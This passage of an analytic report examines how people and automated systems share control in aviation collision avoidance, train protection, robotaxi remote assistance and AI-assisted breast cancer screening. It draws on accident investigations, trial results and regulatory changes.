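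After the Tempe crash, Uber began to monitor operators' attention in real time and put a second operator back in each car. The NTSB said that these changes began to address the problem, but this was a judgment, not a measured reduction in crashes. In principle, if each operator looks away 10% of the time, independently of the other, both look away at the same time only 1% of the time. The benefit can shrink if two bored operators start talking or each relies on the other to watch.

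Shorter shifts are a natural response to the half-hour limit on vigilance, but they would not have been enough in Tempe. The car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, and the operator had looked away for extended periods throughout the trip. Rest breaks can help someone who tires while trying to watch, but they do little when the person has decided that watching is unnecessary.

Testing people with planted errors is harder here than in advisory systems, because a deliberate failure on a public road would be dangerous. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A control room could instead insert a harmless false reading and record how long staff take to report it. This would measure how quickly they notice a problem, but they may still be unable to take over a train line or a power supply.

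The experiments on degrees of automation support keeping the person active, particularly in choosing what to do. Car design can encourage or discourage this. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane-centring and then resumed it. NHTSA did not measure how many crashes each design prevented, so the safety advantage of pausing and resuming is plausible but unproven.

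The work that keeps a supervisor active has to be part of the task. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), recommends that users always have something to think about but don't have to do several things at once. An unrelated chore might keep a supervisor awake while drawing attention away from the machine. Relevant work can also hurt performance. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

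None of these remedies helps much when a failure leaves only a second or two to respond. For such cases, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response, or not building the system at all if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Uber's software instead withheld emergency braking once a crash was unavoidable and left the response to the operator. If the car had started braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to engage, it would have hit Herzberg at about 22 mph rather than 39.

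## The machine takes precedence in emergencies

Bainbridge advises automating the response when a person would have only a second or two to react, but this doesn't require automating everything else. A pilot or train driver can run the system until it reaches a defined danger point, after which the machine takes precedence. On an airliner, the machine issues an instruction that the pilots must follow, while on a railway it applies the brakes itself.

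### How airborne collision avoidance works

Airliners carry equipment known as TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control:

1. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft. Their transponders reply with their height, and the delay before the reply gives their distance.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.
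3. Between 20 and 48 seconds before closest approach, it issues a traffic alert, which tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act.
4. Between 15 and 35 seconds before, it issues an order to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one goes up and the other down.
5. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and starts the manoeuvre within five seconds. The crew reports it to the controller, who should then leave the aircraft's path alone until the conflict is over.

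The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) gives the alert and order times. It also states that the risk of collision falls by a factor of 25 if both crews follow their orders, an estimate that seems to date from about 2000.

The standard climb or descent is 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who reacts in five seconds needs about three more to reach that rate, according to *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). If the order comes 25 seconds before closest approach, each aircraft will have moved about 460 feet by that point. Two aircraft that started at the same height and moved in opposite directions will then be more than 900 feet apart. Each extra second a pilot delays reduces that separation by 25 feet.

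IATA, the airlines' trade association, instructs pilots to follow the order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The order was once advisory and is still officially called a "resolution advisory".

### The collision at Überlingen

The rule was much less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS and were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, controlled from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

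| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's captain obeys, while the Tupolev's crew has just begun to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
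| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Crews therefore needed a clear rule about which to follow, whichever it favored. TCAS was the better choice because it coordinated both aircraft and updated about every second, while the controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and he didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions.

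The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and international guidance left the choice to the pilots. The crew had received TCAS training, but not in a simulator, because their simulators lacked the equipment.

Most of the controller's safeguards were missing. He was working two screens alone while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but the main lines were off and the backup was faulty.

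*ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, describes another such conflict, in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend shortly before TCAS ordered the other aircraft to descend as well.

### What changed afterwards

Three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation rules, to make pilots follow TCAS regardless of any contrary instruction. In 2004, the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS order. It allowed an exception where obeying would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's provisions now give TCAS orders priority, and IATA's guidance is based on them.

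The software changed too. The version on both aircraft could reverse an order if a crew did the opposite, but only under strict conditions, which the BFU found were not met. For example, the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Version 7.1 improved this logic and replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off". According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight crews and operators, some crews had misread the older wording and increased their vertical speed. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists version 7.1 and a newer system, ACAS Xa/Xo, as the only ones that meet current European requirements.

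### How often pilots comply

Aircraft can now transmit their TCAS orders to ground radar stations, so researchers can check whether pilots follow them. Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of European radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,084 encounters in which at least one aircraft received an order, or about one every 8,300 flight hours. They compared each aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the order required.

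| Time after the order | Orders assessed | Followed | Too weak | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1,032 | 38% | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| 12 seconds | 875 | 55% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| 16 seconds | 706 | 58% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

The eight-second figure is too strict a test, since even a pilot who responds exactly as the standard assumes would not quite have reached the required rate by then. Many of the "opposite" responses were probably just late. But lateness does not explain the results for orders to climb or descend. Pilots correctly followed only 14% of the climb orders and 23% of the descend orders that lasted at least 16 seconds, though there were only about 40 of each. FlightGlobal reported that, overall, about half the pilots failed to reach the required rate after an order to climb or descend, even with the generous margin the analysis allowed.

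Pilots report far fewer lapses. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots in which 15% of orders were reportedly not followed, most often because the crew could see the other aircraft. Pilots may not realise that their response was too weak, or may not want to admit it. Their explanation is also doubtful because the radar data show poor compliance at high altitude too, where crews are less likely to see the other aircraft in time.

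A better explanation may be that most orders seem unnecessary. About two-thirds were orders to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and another is flying at the next level. Usually the pilot was about to level off anyway. But a crew can't reliably tell in a few seconds which orders are necessary. EUROCONTROL examined seven of the most serious losses of separation and found that in two, a crew had failed to follow TCAS and only luck prevented a collision.

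The 25-fold reduction in risk is therefore what TCAS can achieve, not what it does achieve with real crews. Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft, but they could not measure how many collisions poor compliance might cause. The benefit of better reversal logic also depends on compliance, and crews correctly followed only two of the five reversed orders in the data.

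Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot or its guidance display. When the autopilot flies it, there is no delay while a pilot reacts. A second function reduces the number of unnecessary orders in congested airspace, which gives pilots more reason to trust the orders they do receive.

### Trains that brake by themselves

Automatic train protection has no compliance problem because it doesn't wait for the driver. An onboard computer receives the distance to the next stop signal or speed limit and calculates the highest speed from which the train can still brake in time. To stop within a distance d while slowing at a constant rate a, a train can travel at no more than

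v = √(2ad).

A train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second every second may travel at up to 135 km/h when it is one kilometre from a red signal, and at up to 95 km/h when it is 500 metres away. If the driver exceeds the limit, the system usually gives a warning and then applies the brakes. Simpler systems check the speed only at certain points, or brake after the train has passed the signal.

In 2008, a commuter train ran past a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had been texting. Congress then required automatic train protection systems on much of the US network, and by the end of 2020 these systems covered about 57,500 miles of route.

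Japan's high-speed trains have a driver and a system that brakes automatically when the train exceeds the speed limit. The line between Tokyo and Osaka has carried more than six billion passengers since 1964 without a passenger dying in a collision or derailment. Automatic braking isn't the only reason for this excellent record, since the line also has no level crossings or slow freight trains. Counting train journeys would measure safety better than counting passengers, because a single crash could kill hundreds.

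These systems can also fail. In 2009, a Washington metro train running under automatic control hit a stationary one, killing nine people. A faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, so the control system treated the line as clear. The operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but too late to prevent the collision. The automatic protection relied on the same circuit, so it could not correct the error.

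### Metros without staff on board

An unattended metro extends automatic protection to the whole journey. In 2018, the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities. Full automation is easier on a metro than on a road because a fenced track keeps out most of the objects a driverless car has to recognise. Every train follows a known path and reports to one control system, and platform doors can keep passengers off the rails. When something goes wrong, stopping is usually safe, although passengers may need help to leave a tunnel.

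Fencing doesn't protect against faults inside the system. In 2019, an unattended train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit the end of the track, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had prevented the motors from receiving the command to change direction. The line had run without drivers for about 25 years. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train collided with a manually driven one, and more than 200 people were hurt.

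Two accidents are too few to show whether unattended metros are safer than staffed ones. To compare them, we would need the number of deaths and injuries per train-kilometre on lines of similar age and design, because automated lines are often newer and more likely to have platform doors. Even if a line has made ten million journeys without a fatal collision, the true rate could still be as high as about three in ten million, at 95% confidence.

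### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when software with this kind of power is wrong. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to change how the aircraft handled when its nose was too high. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so a single fault could activate it in normal flight.

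That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic movements of the tail, but not MCAS. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the column, but if the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. In the real emergencies, the crews also had to deal with false warnings about speed and height.

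The crews could cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The day before the Lion Air crash, a third pilot in the cockpit suggested this to another crew on the same aircraft, and they did it and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

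The redesigned version compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors detect a high angle, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### When the machine should have the last word

Suppose that q is the probability that the danger is real when the machine acts. Let s be the probability that, in a real emergency, the machine prevents an accident that the person would not have prevented. Let k be the probability that the machine causes an accident when the danger is not real. If the accidents are equally serious, machine precedence reduces their number when

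qs > (1 − q)k.

A train that brakes for no reason is usually just late, so k is tiny and the railway can tolerate many false alarms. An unnecessary TCAS order is usually harmless too, if both crews follow it. With the original MCAS, k was high because the software repeatedly pushed a healthy aircraft towards the ground. Five conditions help to keep the left side of the inequality large and the right side small:

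- The person has little time. If a controller has ten minutes to resolve a conflict, there is less reason to overrule them. Precedence should begin only when waiting for human judgment would use up the time needed to act.
- The danger is well defined. A red signal or a collision course can be expressed in distances and speeds. TCAS withholds its orders close to the ground, where an order to descend could be deadly and many aircraft are legitimately near each other, so it could not have prevented the collision with a fire truck at LaGuardia.
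- Independent sensors confirm it. A second sensor helps only if the software uses it and the same fault is unlikely to affect both. When sensors disagree, the system also needs a safe default, which for a train is to brake and for MCAS was to do nothing.
- The action has been tested with ordinary crews, including when the machine is wrong. Tests should cover repeated activation, simultaneous alarms and one person disobeying, since each of these contributed to an accident described here.
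- People can switch it off in time. The control has to work at the speeds and forces of a real emergency, and crews need to know when to use it.

Letting people switch the machine off conflicts with the purpose of giving it precedence, because they can also do so when it is right. In 2015, the crew of a steam train at Wootton Bassett in England disabled its protection system, passed a red signal and stopped across a junction. An express had gone through less than a minute earlier. A railway can reduce this risk by recording every use of the switch and requiring the signaller's permission for a train to continue without protection. A pilot countering a faulty system has no time to ask permission, so an aircraft needs a switch that works immediately, with any review after landing.

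## The machine calls a remote person for help

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so when its software can't work out how to proceed, it contacts a worker in an operations centre, who may be thousands of miles away. Unlike Uber's operator in Tempe, this worker usually doesn't watch the car between requests.

### From question to answer

A typical request has five steps:

1. The software meets an ambiguous scene, such as an unusual road closure. The car slows down, stops or carries on, depending on what it can do safely.
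2. It sends a question, with video, to a pool of staff. A program assigns the question to someone trained for that kind of request.
3. The worker looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path.
4. The software compares the answer with what the car's sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The worker returns to the pool.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and most described a procedure in which the vehicle asks a remote person for help. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, replied that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software resolves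 the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. Many requests are therefore precautions, and the car could have managed without help.

### Advice and remote driving

*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles' draft of rules it later adopted, separates two jobs. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

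Delay matters much more for remote driving, because the driver sees an old picture and the car receives the driver's response late. Waymo's link to its staff in the Philippines typically takes 250 milliseconds each way. Driving a car over such a link would add half a second to the driver's reaction time, during which the car would travel nearly seven metres at 30 mph, or just over two at 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

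Companies that allow remote driving therefore limit the speed. Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

When a remote worker only advises the car, a half-second connection delay makes little difference if the worker needs several seconds to answer and the car keeps checking the road. Markey's office criticises Waymo because its overseas link is slower than its domestic one (150 milliseconds), but waiting for a free worker can take far longer than the delay on either link.

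A lost connection also affects remote driving and remote advice differently. A remote driver who loses the link can no longer brake, so the car must be able to stop by itself. A car that loses its remote adviser can keep driving and look for a place to pull over. If a jammed street has no such place, the car blocks a lane until the link returns or someone comes to move it.

### How many people a fleet needs

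The average number of staff busy at any moment is

number of cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes. That makes 500 requests an hour, which keeps about 17 people busy. But a company that employs exactly 17 will answer slowly, because requests arrive unevenly. Erlang's formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives these average waits if requests arrive independently and vary in length:

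| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | over 5 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 12 seconds |
| 22 | 76% | under 4 seconds |

Three extra people nearly eliminate the wait, as long as the cars' problems are unrelated. If one event made every car request help twenty times as often, the company would need about 333 people just to keep up. If all 1,000 cars sent one request and then waited, 20 people would take 100 minutes to answer them. Each request might also take longer than usual, because staff would be dealing with blocked streets.

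The average ratio of staff to cars is a poor measure of this risk. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That could be more than enough on a normal day and far too few in a citywide emergency. Staff elsewhere can help if the problem is limited to one city, but not if a faulty software update affects the whole fleet.

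The ratio does show that these workers are not secretly driving the cars. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week at the time, or about 34 for each hour an assistant was on duty. Even if the assistants were never idle, they would have had less than two minutes per ride on average.

### What the companies disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff help their vehicles. Waymo called its request rates and staffing ratios trade secrets but did say how many assistants it has worldwide. About half of them work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only US staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

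Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's own guidelines. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but it doesn't measure how often the assistants' answers are right. Waymo judges staff on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage hasty answers if supervisors weigh speed too heavily.

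Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, monitors how busy its staff are and can reduce the number of taxis available when staff have too much to do. This is a sensible safeguard, but it works best when used before many cars have stopped in the streets.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. According to the company's account, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog delayed some answers and added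 to the congestion.

City and state officials describe the consequences:

- Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).
- Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders handled at least two of these, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.
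- At least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, found their path blocked.

The Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but the Assembly's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. Ordinary traffic jams may also have caused some of the stops. The 7,000 successful crossings are equally hard to interpret, because Waymo's account doesn't give the number of attempts.

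The human check seems to have caused much of the trouble. Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution when one signal fails, because a few seconds' delay does little harm. But when signals fail across a city, staff get more requests than they can answer. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

Extra staff might not have cleared the streets quickly. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to move particular cars first. This is hard if each remote assistant handles one car at a time and nobody is looking at the whole street.

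Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo also promised a software update to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". Having cars ask remote assistants fewer questions would prevent the same backlog, but it would also remove a check at intersections where a mistake could cause a collision. To weigh these effects, a regulator would need to know how often the assistants had stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing.

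Philip Koopman, the engineer who doubted Tesla's remedy for inattentive drivers, wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis could also cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic signals, and the cars would then need a way to get off emergency routes without remote help.

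### Wrong answers and questions never asked

The companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's sensors can show that a suggested path would hit a cyclist, but they are a weaker check on an assistant's answer to a factual question, because the car requests help when its software can't settle the question.

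Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driver's licence, a fair question because many countries don't require drivers to stop for school buses. But the cars' software was also a problem, and Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025 over how they behaved around stopped school buses, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*.

A car that misreads a scene may never ask for help. In May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. Roads & Bridges reports that in some cases the software had failed to recognise the zone properly.

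Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101 on November 5, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic the next day. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo said the incidents on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

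### Are these services safer than human drivers?

Waymo's newest comparison covers about 271 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of fault. The first two rows below use figures from Waymo's safety data page, and the third uses figures from its announcement of the results. The last two columns are calculated from the published reductions.

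| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Human benchmark (about) | Waymo (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,025 | 184 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. There were only about three serious crashes, but even that count is consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%, if the benchmark is right. Deaths are harder to compare because, at the US average of a little over one per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three deaths over this distance.

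The benchmark is the main source of doubt. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Quartz (2026) reports that the research was peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also reports that analysts point out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk or texting. A city choosing between robotaxis and professional taxi drivers would need a stricter comparison.

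The averages also don't show whether the cars are safe in a particular setting. An earlier edition of Waymo's data page used human crash rates on surface streets, which can't show how the cars compare on freeways. The DMV could therefore reasonably call Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard" even while the company's overall crash record was excellent. Crash counts also omit harm that happens without a collision, such as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late.

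For a government interested in oversight, the biggest gap in these figures is that they measure the car and its remote staff together, because staff were available throughout those miles. Nobody has published a crash rate for the software alone. The comparison suggests that the combination is safer than human drivers, but it doesn't show whether the staff contribute to that safety. They may mostly keep the service moving, since a car without help would often stop. They can also make the car less safe, as they did at the school bus. A company could investigate this by simulating what its cars would have done if recorded requests had received no answer or a wrong one.

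### What licensing bodies require

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, remote assistants and drivers must have a valid driver's licence, though a foreign one counts. They must also be able to immobilise the car and follow instructions from first responders. Since July, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. This requirement directly addresses the 53-minute hold, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for advice.

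Companies must now also report when a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, but only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, receives advice and then continues would not count. In the power cut, the rule would have covered the 63 retrievals but probably missed most of the 1,593 stops.

The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size and the hours, roads or weather in which it operates. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It could use these powers to stop a company from running more cars than its staff can support in an emergency, but it would need to know how requests for help rise when signals or networks fail. The California Public Utilities Commission, which reviews passenger safety plans, approved Waymo's updated plan in August, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

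According to Markey's report, the federal government requires companies to report crashes but has no general standard for remote assistance. But when NHTSA exempted Zoox's vehicles from some federal requirements, it set training and reporting conditions for the company's remote staff. Markey's office announced that he has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations and is drafting legislation.

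In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the licensing of companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and regulations will set most of the detail. The Act makes the licensed operator responsible for detecting problems during a journey as well as responding to them. The operator's duty therefore extends beyond answering requests to cases such as a car driving into a closed lane without requesting help.

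## The machine clears some cases and passes on the rest

A driverless taxi signals for human help when its software meets something it can't resolve. A screening programme can instead set a threshold in advance and have software score each case. Under full deferral, the machine clears every case below the threshold and people decide the rest. In a more cautious version, a person still looks at every case, but low-scoring ones get less scrutiny, such as one reader instead of two. The main breast screening trials use the cautious version, while some eye and tuberculosis programmes let the machine clear cases alone.

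### What moving the threshold does

Let A be the number of ill people the machine clears, B the number of ill people it passes to staff, and s the share of those whom staff flag. Then

total misses = A + (1 − s)B.

In the invented programme from the first section, 100 of 10,000 people are ill, and staff working alone flag 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. Suppose software gives 7,000 people a low score, 2,000 a medium score and 1,000 a high score, and these groups contain 5, 15 and 80 ill people.

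| Machine clears | Ill people cleared | Ill people missed by staff | Total misses | False alarms | Cases read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 20 | 20 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Low scores | 5 | 19 | 24 | 145 | 3,000 |
| Low and medium scores | 20 | 16 | 36 | 46 | 1,000 |

Clearing the low-scoring cases adds four misses and avoids 350 false alarms. Clearing the medium-scoring cases as well adds another 12 misses and avoids another 99 false alarms. A programme that considers a miss as bad as 50 false alarms should therefore clear the low-scoring cases but not the medium-scoring ones.

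Letting the machine clear cases can reduce total misses if staff use the time saved to have a second person read the remaining cases. If the second reader raised the staff's sensitivity on those 3,000 cases from 80% to 85%, the programme would miss about 19 people, one fewer than when one person read everything. It would also need 6,000 readings instead of 10,000.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the AI procedure:

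1. Software named Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unaided and then switched on marks that showed suspicious areas.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
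5. In both groups, radiologists could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, and people always made the final decision.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared between screens, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
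| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screen. This count was the trial's main outcome because it reveals misses that nobody could see at the time.

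The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept any ratio below 1.20. MASAI therefore showed that the AI procedure was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly assigned groups this large should contain similar numbers of cancers, so without AI many of the extra ones would probably have been found at the next screening round or never. Finding a cancer earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to needless treatment, and both count as successes in the sensitivity figure. The mix of cancers is fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76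 were invasive and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts. Results from the next screening round would show more clearly how many of the extra cancers were simply found earlier.

### What if nobody had read the low scores?

A person read every image in MASAI, so we can estimate what full deferral would have missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, gives the results by score for the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

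| Score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

If the software had cleared cases scored 1 to 7 by itself, it would have spared radiologists about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. Clearing cases scored 8 and 9 as well would have raised the number of missed cancers to 36.

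Six may be too low an estimate. The radiologists knew which examinations had low scores, and the trial's designers hoped this knowledge would make them less inclined to recall healthy women. It could also have made them less likely to notice a cancer.

### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared mammogram reading with and without AI for 461,818 women at 12 German sites. In the study, called PRAIM, software from the company Vara tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as "normal". It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these harmless, the software showed an alert and the suspicious area, and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

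The women were not randomly assigned, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. They could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the usual program had better tools for difficult images. The AI group therefore contained more of the easy cases.

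To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of examination that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and reversed the result for recalls. It seems reasonable, and the finding held up under several other methods, but a result that depends this much on a statistical model is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in MASAI. The study had no data yet on interval cancers, and some of its authors work for Vara.

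In PRAIM, radiologists using AI software recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower.

But radiologists who used the AI software found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations, while those who didn't found 0.23. The tag may have made the AI users look less carefully, as they typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 on one with no tag or alert. The difference in cancers is barely larger than chance would produce, and the radiologists had chosen which software to use, so this is only a warning sign. At the higher rate, the AI group would have found about 16 more cancers, far fewer than the 204 diagnosed after radiologists accepted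 a safety-net alert.

According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other changes over the same period could explain part of the difference.

### The UK trial

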